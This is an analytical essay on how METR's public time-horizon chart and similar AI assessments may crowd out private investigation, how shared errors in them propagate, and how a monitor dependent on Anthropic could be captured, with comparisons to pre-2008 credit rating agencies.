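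Actors may investigate too little or too much, partly because differences between their choices may affect everyone. Suppose governments with different estimates of AI progress adopt different safety rules, and developers move to wherever the rules are weakest. A government that improved its estimate would tend to bring its rules closer to the average, which would help other governments. It has no reason to count that benefit, so it investigates too little. When variety is useful, as it might be if laboratories were trying different approaches to the same safety problem, actors investigate too much because they ignore how the loss of variety affects others.

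Actors may also care more about matching one another than is good for the group, in which case they investigate too little. Pavan found that they also consult too few sources, and favour those that are easy to interpret over those that are more difficult but accurate. Analysts are likely to behave this way because their employers often judge them against a consensus. An analyst might, for example, read METR's chart closely and skip a long risk report.

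Finally, an actor may respond too weakly to the truth. If a dangerous AI model would mostly harm people outside the company that built it, the company has too little reason to act on evidence of danger, and so too little reason to look for it. In the three-step model with α = 0, *c* = 0.01 and τθ = 1, a company with β = 1 acquires 9 units of precision. If the public wants the company to respond twice as strongly, the best amount is 19 units.

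Morris and Shin's game contains two of these influences, and they have opposite effects. Players want to match each other more than is good for the group, but the group gains from differences between their actions. Which influence is stronger depends on how much weight players give their own findings in their decisions. Ui's formulas imply that players investigate too much when that weight is more than half and too little when it is less. With the constant unit cost in the table, the weight is 90% without an assessment and 60% when the assessment's precision is 3. It falls below half once the precision passes 4. Beyond that point crowding out is harmful, but players still benefit from improvements in the assessment.

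If the same rule applied to AI, a ministry that based its view mainly on METR's chart would be investigating too little, but making the chart worse would be a poor way to get the ministry to investigate more.

### When users' learning or costs are harder to predict

Ui reached a less reassuring result in the 2022 model of flexible learning, where players can design any private signal. For Morris and Shin's game, the formulas imply that a better assessment can do harm once α is above about 0.38, compared with 0.5 when private information is fixed and 0.75 when players choose only its precision and ρ is 1.

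The harm also comes later in Ui's model than in Morris and Shin's. Morris and Shin's players are harmed by improvements to an assessment that is poor compared with their private information. Ui's players always benefit from improvements to a very poor assessment, because without good public information they put a wasteful amount of effort into learning, so publishing nothing is never best. Improvements harm them when the assessment is good but they still do some investigation. With α = 0.5, improvements help until the players' own learning removes only a third of the uncertainty that the assessment leaves. Further improvements make them worse off until they stop learning, after which improvements help again.

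A monitor seldom knows what investigation costs its users. In a separate paper, Ui asked how precise an assessment should be if its publisher knows only that marginal cost is constant or rising, and wants to make the worst case as good as possible for users. He found that for players in Morris and Shin's game, it should be as precise as possible.

The worst case is always a constant unit cost. In the table, the 90th unit costs the same whether marginal cost is constant or rising, but all 90 units together cost twice as much when it is constant. Since a better assessment always helps players with a constant unit cost, it also improves the worst case. This argument doesn't cover investigations with set-up costs, such as a bank's first test suite. A publisher that knew its users had steeply rising costs and a very high α might also do better on average by publishing a less precise assessment.

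### People who bear the cost of other people's errors

All these results cover only the actors' own losses. When a ministry misjudges AI progress, most of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose that errors also harm outsiders, in proportion to the players' own losses from them. In the constant-cost row of the table, the assessment saves the players 30 and adds 27 to their losses from errors. If the harm to outsiders is more than a ninth as large as the players' own loss from errors, the overall gain becomes a loss. For other values of α, the threshold is (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.5, the harm to outsiders would have to exceed the players' own loss. With α = 0, less investigation doesn't reduce accuracy, so outsiders lose nothing.

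Outsiders care about how accurate the actors' decisions are, not about how much the actors save. Ui also calculated when better public information is certain to bring actions closer to the truth, leaving out the cost of investigation. This requires α to be below

ρ / (2(ρ + 1))

With a constant unit cost, the limit is zero, so any wish to match others makes actions less accurate as long as the actors still investigate. The limit is ¼ when ρ is 1 and approaches ½ as ρ grows. Steeply rising costs therefore help outsiders, because actors cut their investigation less, but such costs also reduce the savings that make crowding out attractive to the actors.

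Outsiders may also care more about the average action than about any single one. Electricity customers, for instance, may care more about companies' total investment in data centres than about any one company's share. Morris and Shin considered a central bank that wants the average action to be as close as possible to the truth. If there were ten actors, and public and private signals were equally precise, the bank would want each actor to give its private finding 10/11 of the weight. This is because the errors in ten separate findings mostly cancel when the actions are averaged. An actor concerned only with its own accuracy would give its finding half the weight, and Anna gave hers a third.

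### How private findings improve the next assessment

Apart from Wong's model of a central bank, the models discussed so far also treat the monitor's evidence as independent of what its users discover. In practice, monitors learn from company records, staff surveys, interviews, leaks and forecasts, so the next public assessment may be worse if others investigate less.

Economists have studied this problem in settings where people learn by watching what others do. Someone who acts on their own finding reveals some of what they know. Others benefit from that information, but the person gets nothing for revealing it, so they give their own finding too little weight. Vives credits this result to papers from 1993 and 1997, also published under the name Vives, and to work by Amador and Weill (2010, 2012). In extreme cases, people ignore their own information and copy one another.

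The same reasoning applies to paying for information. Take α = 0, β = 1, *c* = 0.01 and τθ = 1, so that each actor buys 9 − τy units of private precision. Suppose the monitor's own tests give its assessment a precision of 3, and each unit of private precision adds half a unit to the following year's assessment. This ignores any overlap between the errors in the assessment and those in the private information. The assessment's precision then settles at 5, and each actor buys 4 units.

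The monitor now improves its own tests, so that they contribute 6 instead of 3.

| | Precision of the assessment | Private precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5 | 4 |
| Year 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 3 | 7.25 | 1.75 |
| Eventually | 7 | 2 |

In year 1, the monitor still benefits from what actors learned the year before, so the assessment reaches a precision of 8. Actors respond by cutting their investigation to 1 unit. This leaves the monitor with much less outside evidence in year 2, and the assessment gets worse. Actors then investigate a little more, and the swings become smaller each year.

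An improvement of 3 units in the monitor's tests ends up raising the assessment's precision by only 2, because the monitor also relies on private findings, which become less precise. Each actor still gains, but it saves the cost of 2 units of private precision instead of 3.

It also leads actors to investigate too little. Before the improvement, they would all have been better off in the long run if each had bought about 5.5 units of research instead of 4, because everyone would have had a better assessment. No single actor would do this, since it would pay the full cost of its extra research and get only a tiny share of the benefit. But the extra research would have reduced the average actor's total loss only from 0.140 to about 0.137.

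A monitor's reputation can do more damage than an improvement in its tests, because reputation can reduce private investigation without any improvement to offset the loss. If actors come to believe that the assessment is 2 units more precise than it is, each does 2 units less private investigation, and the next assessment loses 1 unit of precision.

How much of this applies to AI depends on where the monitor gets its evidence. As with Wong's feedback effect, it should affect METR's time horizons less than the International AI Safety Report. But METR's assessment of Anthropic would have been much weaker if the company had kept poor records. Forecasts are a particular problem because, if forecasters extrapolate METR's chart instead of doing their own research, a monitor that surveys them will mostly get METR's findings back and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

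Financial markets are an exception to the claim that people rely too little on what they find out for themselves. Vives, in *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare in Market Games*, explains that the usual reasoning doesn't hold when traders can make their orders depend on the price. Their trades then affect others by changing the price as well as by revealing information. Traders may give their private information too much weight, so a fall in research by investors in AI companies needn't be a loss, even if market prices become less informative.

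### Which cuts would matter for AI

The case that less private investigation is a gain is strongest for banks that would otherwise repeat METR's measurements. Their findings would rarely reach METR, and most of what they learned would already be public. The savings would recur, since such tests soon go out of date. People who can evaluate advanced AI are scarce, and a bank that no longer needed them to measure time horizons could have them study how AI handles the bank's loan applications. The gain would be smaller if many banks made the same misjudgement and lent too much to AI companies, since the banks' customers and taxpayers might then bear part of the cost.

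If developers do less research on their rivals, the loss may also be small. Much of the value to a developer comes from getting ahead of its rivals, at their expense. Some of the research could still be useful to the public, for example if one company discovered a dangerous flaw in another's model and reported it.

If a developer studied the dangers of its own models less, the loss would be much more harmful. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from a mistake, the developer probably has too little reason to investigate already, and monitors depend on what it finds. Fortunately, a public chart is unlikely to displace this work.

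Government testing is more vulnerable to crowding out, especially in states that can't compel access. A ministry's decisions affect a whole population, so the harm from less accurate decisions could far exceed the money it saves by testing less. Governments that want their AI rules to match have a positive α, so they could all save money while making worse decisions for the people they govern.

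## What happens when the public assessment is wrong

Until March 3, 2026, METR's time horizons contained a statistical mistake. The software that fitted a success curve to each AI's results penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones. When METR corrected the mistake, the horizons of recent AIs fell by up to 20%. Until then, everyone who used METR's numbers shared the same error.

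### How crowding out magnifies a common error

Suppose the public assessment in the three-step model is too high by an amount *e*. Each actor's action moves by *b*y × *e* as a result, and so does the average action. If AI progress had really been faster by *e*, and everyone had known it, the average action would have moved by β/(1 − α) × *e*. The error therefore causes this share of the response to a real change:

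τy / ((1 − α)τx + τy + τθ)

With a constant unit cost, actors adjust τx until the bottom line equals β/√c, which makes the share τy√c/β.

In the running example with α = 0.5, an assessment with a precision of 9 ends private investigation, and the share is 0.9. Actors respond to a mistake almost as strongly as they would to a real change. If they had kept the 18 units of private precision they acquired without a monitor, the share would have been 0.47. With the rising marginal cost, they keep about 8.7 units, and the share is about 0.63.

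The coordination weight α doesn't appear in the constant-cost formula, so the share is also 0.9 when α is zero. But actors who want to match each other respond more strongly to everything, so the same error moves the average action by 1.8*e* when α is 0.5 and by 0.9*e* when α is zero.

A more precise assessment usually contains smaller errors, which ought to help. The table shows the combined result for α = 0.5.

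| Public precision τy | Typical error in the assessment | Effect on the average action | Effect if private precision stayed at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

When the assessment's precision rises from 4 to 9, its typical error shrinks by a third, but the error's effect on the average action grows by half because actors rely on the assessment so much more. Beyond 9, actors have already stopped investigating privately, so further gains in precision reduce the effect. In this example, a common error does the most damage when the assessment is just precise enough to end private investigation.

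### When trust exceeds accuracy

Suppose actors believe that the assessment's precision is 9 when it is really 3. They buy no private information, and give the assessment 90% of the weight and their prior belief 10%. The variance of their error is

0.9² × 1/3 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.28

They expect the variance to be 0.10. If they had known the assessment's true precision, they would have bought 12 units of their own, and the variance would have been about 0.06.

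Most of the damage comes from skipping the investigation. If they learned the truth too late to investigate, they could still give the assessment less weight, but that would only reduce the variance to 0.25. If they had done the 12 units of investigation, the variance would have been about 0.08, even if they still trusted the assessment too much.

Private findings also let an actor check the assessment. For an actor with 12 units of its own, the typical gap between its findings and the assessment would be almost 50% larger than it expected. Even so, it would need about twenty assessments with independent errors to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. An actor with no private findings has to wait for events to prove the assessment wrong.

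METR has acknowledged the limits of its accuracy. Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update. According to Newsroom America, one of them, Matt Putz, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Users who take this seriously have more reason to investigate for themselves. Those who rely on METR's reputation instead are like the actors who believe the precision is 9 when it is 3.

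Users can also share a mistake that the monitor didn't make. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, described a wave of alarmed social media posts in May 2026, after METR's chart reached 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Marcus objected that the figure covered only software tasks and required success only half the time. METR states both limits itself. But if thousands of people read "16 hours of software work, half the time" as "16 hours of any work", their errors don't cancel out, just as an error by METR wouldn't.

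### The chance that someone notices

If each independent checker has a 30% chance of catching an error, a single checker misses it 70% of the time, and five checkers all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If crowding out reduces the number of checkers from five to one, the error is about four times as likely to go uncaught.

This protection is much weaker when the checkers share data. Suppose half of all errors are in the monitor's data and can't be caught by anyone who reuses it, and each checker catches the other errors 60% of the time. Each checker still catches 30% of errors overall, but now all five miss an error 51% of the time. A sixth checker using the same data would barely reduce that figure, and no number of additional checkers using it could bring the figure below 50%. A sixth checker with new data and a 30% chance of catching any error would reduce it to 35%.

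Repeated evidence can add little, as METR's repeated runs of each AI on the same task show. In a re-analysis with Drew Nguyen, William Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so someone who has seen one run can often guess the results of the others.

Analysts who share data can also agree on a conclusion that the data don't support. METR's curves show AIs succeeding less often on longer tasks. Hamilton and Ord separately concluded from them that an AI's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that the curves can't show this. If the risk is constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others, easy tasks dominate the successes at long durations, and the overall curve looks as if risk were falling. Repeated runs of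 the same task can help distinguish these explanations. In such runs by five leading AIs from METR's first data release, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A study like this can expose a fault in METR's tasks, but a fault in the method would affect both sets of results. The study also fitted a different curve and ranked the AIs in much the same order.

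Two numbers from the same monitor may not be independent either. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% ones, because the same two-parameter curve produces both. As a result, getting better at very hard tasks can even lower an AI's 80% horizon.

Some weaknesses may affect every monitor. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If he is right, METR's chart and Epoch AI's index could both appear to show progress speeding up, and readers still couldn't tell whether it had.

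Monitors also tend to measure the work that is easiest to grade. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, and suggested that developers hadn't focused their recent training on that setup. It added that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of detecting a change.

Outsiders are least able to catch an error when the evidence is secret. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its November assessment. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders would find it very hard to spot even an honest mistake in METR's interpretation.

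### What critics have found in the time horizons

Critics have examined METR's chart much more closely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected mainly to how METR measured the time tasks take people. METR recruited engineers largely through its staff's professional contacts and used 286 successful attempts on 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. Because it paid the engineers by the hour, many may have had little reason to hurry, though it also offered bonuses for success and speed. METR's staff solved some problems from its own code 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits did. If the measured human times are too long, the chart overstates the AIs' horizons.

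Witkin also worried that AIs had memorised published solutions. METR later checked this by leaving every public task out of its enlarged set. Most AIs' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

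One way to judge the size of these errors is to convert them into time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a chart that shows them at twice their true length is 3.6 months ahead of reality. The table shows the same conversion for other possible errors.

| Possible correction | Effect on 50% horizons | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower | 1.2 |
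| Fitting a different success curve | Up to 35% lower | 2.2 |
| Allowing for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower | 1.9 |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Removing a systematic error in human times | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 |
| Using the times of METR's own staff | 5 to 18 times lower | 8 to 15 |

The first three effects come from METR and the next two from ErnestScribbler. The last effect assumes that METR's staff would have the same advantage on every task, which is unlikely because they were working on code they already knew. With the older doubling time of seven months, each figure in the last column would be almost twice as large.

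The corrections don't all go in the same direction, and most are small compared with the uncertainty that METR already reports. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That implies a typical error of about three months of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up last quarter.

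The results have also become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model as AIs approach the end of METR's task list. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% for longer, and there were few long tasks to correct it.

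### Whether the trend survives

METR's defenders can accept many of these criticisms and still trust the trend. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14% when the analysis included uncertainty about the human times.

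Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential trend either. They changed the estimates most for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, their estimates nearly matched METR's. Their corrections therefore matter more for the history of AI progress than for a decision about the latest AIs. They also point out that 29% of METR's task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times.

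Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. People with the right expertise might save little time on a one-minute task but a great deal on a ten-hour one. METR's horizons have risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, which is nearly eight doublings. If the times for the long tasks were five times too long and those for the short ones were correct, the true rise would be about five and a half doublings. Progress would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 40% longer.

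ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could make the doubling time wrong. Only METR has the data to test this, and ErnestScribbler asked METR to release it.

Other benchmarks show similar trends, but Witkin gives this little weight. In a reply on the website of Transformer, which published his essay, he argued that many of those benchmarks use guesses of how long tasks take people instead of measured times, and that developers train their models to do well on all of them. The benchmarks would then be like checkers in the earlier calculation who tend to miss the same errors.

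Jonas Moss showed in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but make very different forecasts. An investor who extends the chart to 2030 is relying on one of these models, but can't tell from the data which one is right.

These critics show that METR's reputation hasn't ended outside scrutiny. Fithian and Nguyen are statisticians at Berkeley, Zhao is a data scientist in Shenzhen, and ErnestScribbler writes under a pseudonym. But they all reused METR's data, and crowding out should affect that kind of checking least, because it takes few resources and can bring attention to whoever does it.

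### How long it takes to rebuild

Actors who discover that they trusted an assessment too much may not be able to resume investigating immediately. In the example of misplaced trust, they would want 12 units of private precision, but suppose they can add only 3 every six months.

| Time since discovery | Private precision | Variance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.14 |
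| 1 year | 6 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.06 |

They need a year to become as accurate as they thought they already were. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in that year, so a ministry that began by planning 16-hour tasks would need 160-hour tasks by the end. At the rates assumed earlier, timing people on 50 of the longer tasks would cost $2.4 million instead of $120,000, and each task would take a person about a month of full-time work.

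METR has trouble keeping up even though it does this work all the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build new ones. In March 2026, none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of the year. METR also warns that it may measure some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited.

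A ministry may take longer to regain access to a developer than to rebuild its staff or tasks, because if its contacts there have lapsed, it may have to start again with people who have no reason to trust it.

### Too high or too low

When an assessment overstates AI progress, people who act early make most of the mistakes. Investors pay for data centres that nobody needs yet, companies give AI work that it can't do, and governments may impose limits too soon. Companies should notice their mistake within months, since they can see whether the work gets done, but an investor whose bet depends on what AI can do in 2030 may not find out for years.

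One of the extrapolations of METR's chart that Naam criticises puts the 80% horizon of the leading AIs at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between real work and METR's original tasks. But any large company that uses AI agents could look for a similar gap in its own records.

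When an assessment underestimates AI progress, people who wait are making a mistake. A government might put off writing emergency rules, or a developer might release a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. The mistake may go unnoticed until the model does something nobody had prepared for.

Some evidence suggests that public assessments also understate AI progress. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and have done so better than their measured horizons would suggest. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's measure probably understates the rate of progress because it requires the same success rate on tasks of every length. METR's own team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz points out, although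 six weeks earlier the company had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

Which errors people catch also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the earlier example of a yes-or-no decision, the sceptical government orders a check only after an alarming assessment, so its experts have an 80% chance of discovering a false alarm but no chance of discovering a false reassurance. A government that already thinks acceleration is 90% likely checks only a reassuring assessment. Errors that agree with what people already think are the most likely to survive. Many forecasters expected little acceleration in 2026, so they would probably be more likely to miss a false reassurance than a false alarm.

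Mistakes of equal size can also do unequal harm. Suppose a government plans to start drafting emergency rules when horizons reach one month of human work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a chart that is too high by a factor of 2.3 makes the government start about four months early, and one that is too low by the same factor makes it start about four months late. Starting early wastes some officials' time if the rules turn out to be unnecessary, while starting late leaves models the government had meant to cover without rules for four months.

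## Capture of a monitor that others depend on

*Capture* is influence over a monitor by a party that gains from a particular assessment. Such a party would push every assessment in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes can make an assessment too high or too low. A developer about to sell shares might want its progress to look fast, and one that fears new regulation might want it to look slow. Governments and investment funds can also prefer particular results.

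A party has a motive to capture an assessment only if the assessment changes what people do. *measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's time-horizon chart has probably brought more venture capital into AI. Its evidence is mostly public statements like Sequoia's, which show that investors cite the chart but not how much they invested because of it.

### Why capture pays more when others stop investigating

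The argument in this part is an inference from the three-step model, not a finding about any real monitor. Suppose a company can secretly shift the public assessment by an amount *s*. Each unit of that shift moves the average action by *b*y, and each unit by which the average action moves is worth *g* to the company. With probability *q*, someone exposes the company and it pays a penalty *F*. Capture then pays if

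*g* × *b*y × *s* > *q* × *F*

Crowding out increases the left side, because users who investigate less give the assessment more weight. It also lowers *q*, because fewer people have findings that could contradict the assessment.

In the running example with α = 0.5, *b*y is 0.8 when the assessment's precision is 4, and 1.8 when the precision is 9 and private investigation has stopped. The company keeps its gain even if someone exposes it, since users have already acted. The table shows the company's gain minus its expected penalty when *g* and *F* are both 100, *s* is 0.5, and each outside checker has a 30% chance of exposing the company.

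| | Five checkers (83% chance of exposure) | One checker (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 4, *b*y = 0.8 | 40 − 83 = −43 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Precision 9, *b*y = 1.8 | 90 − 83 = 7 | 90 − 30 = 60 |

Heavier reliance on the monitor or fewer checkers would alone make capture slightly profitable. Crowding out causes both, which changes the company's expected result from a loss of 43 to a gain of 60.

The penalty might also grow, because a monitor that more people trust has a bigger reputation to lose. If *F* rose in proportion to *b*y, it would go from 100 to 225. Five checkers would then deter capture, with an expected penalty of 187 against a gain of 90. A single checker still wouldn't, because the expected penalty would be only about 68, and *F* would have to exceed 300 to deter capture.

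A patient company would also prefer a small slant to a large one. If an assessment has a precision of 4 and a user has 10 units of private precision, the user would need about eleven assessments with independent errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a slant of 0.5, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a slant of 0.25, the user would need about 44. Halving the slant therefore halves the company's gain from each assessment, but the user needs four times as many assessments to detect it.

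Users who see the incentive can partly protect themselves by trusting the assessment less and investigating more, as the distrustful ministry did in an earlier example. So whoever captures the monitor gains most when users don't suspect the capture, or suspect it but lack the resources to investigate.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) reports a similar result for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. It models agencies that earn more by pleasing the companies they rate. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more readily when more investors take the ratings at face value, and when failures that would damage an agency's reputation are less likely.

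### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best-documented case of a monitor that depends on the company it assesses. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29.

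Anthropic gave METR figures on each main stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff. According to Brinsa, the access was better than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

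METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers behind the estimate. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

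When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

A reader can check some of this against public benchmark scores. The rest comes from records that Anthropic controls.

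### How a developer could influence a monitor

The most obvious pressure on a monitor comes from its need for access. METR noted in its assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This matters even if no company makes a threat, because a monitor knows what it would lose. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, so METR can't do what a government supervisor does inside a bank.

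Voluntary access can also be narrower than a company promised. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but judges that they don't meet the pledge.

A developer can also control what a monitor publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions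 without revealing what they covered.

Redactions can mislead readers even when the monitor's conclusions stay intact. Suppose a monitor has ten equally strong findings, five pointing to fast progress and five to slow. If the company redacts four of the findings of fast progress, readers see one finding of fast progress and five of slow. They can correct for this only if they know that something is missing and trust the monitor's summary of all ten.

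In September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned about this kind of trust. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra wrote that outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should be able to read its evidence and judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. Publishing the evidence, Cotra argued, would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Six weeks later, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

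A company can also influence what gets measured. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, but outsiders now have only its own account of how it uses its computing power. Readers seldom notice when a measurement is missing, and they know about this one only because METR disclosed it.

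Jobs at AI companies are another possible influence, since these companies want to hire people who are good at evaluating AI. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The hope of a future offer is harder to disclose, because there may be no record of it.

Personal relationships raise the same difficulty. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

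METR is better protected on money. It relies on donations, hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. It does use a significant amount of free tokens from the companies to run their models, including some that Anthropic supplied for this assessment. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay for some of these tokens if a company stopped supplying them.

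Funders other than developers might also want a particular answer. METR's donors include Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Governments and traders can gain from a change in beliefs about AI. A monitor with many donors can risk displeasing any one of them if none supplies too much of its money.

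### Dependence without proof of capture

These facts show that METR depends on Anthropic. They don't show that Anthropic has captured it.

METR took no payment for the November assessment and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether any finding depended significantly on that information. Without that right, readers couldn't have told whether the evidence was thin or the best of it had been redacted.

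On October 15, while METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, under separate terms. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

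METR's record is better evidence of whether it has been captured than its contracts are. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes, but still directed readers to the original, more critical one. METR was critical again in November, when it said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

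It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have wanted in November. A finding of rapid progress might please investors, and it supported the chief executive's September call for a slower pace. But it also implied that Anthropic's own safety policy might already require more of the company. These opposing incentives make a slant harder for outsiders to detect, because they don't know which direction to expect it in.

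A monitor could criticise a survey freely and still avoid a conclusion that would end its access, and outsiders couldn't tell. An honest monitor can also be wrong because a company has chosen what to show it. When METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it said its own practices wouldn't be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. The February report relied substantially on internal evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR didn't examine whether leaving it out was appropriate.

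### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world relied on three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to judge how safe bonds were. The agencies gave their highest grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from American mortgages. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade.

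The usual explanation is that bond issuers paid for the ratings, regulations made investors use them, and investors therefore did less checking of their own. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

Who paid for ratings did affect them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match. The rise came from bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit quality, where an agency had the most reason to be generous.

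Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) supports the same conclusion with evidence from more recent products. It examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which bundle debts together and sell them in slices of differing safety. One of the top agencies often allowed a larger triple-A slice than its own main model implied, and the products with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. Bad judgment could explain some of this, but honest errors should have made some triple-A slices too small as well.

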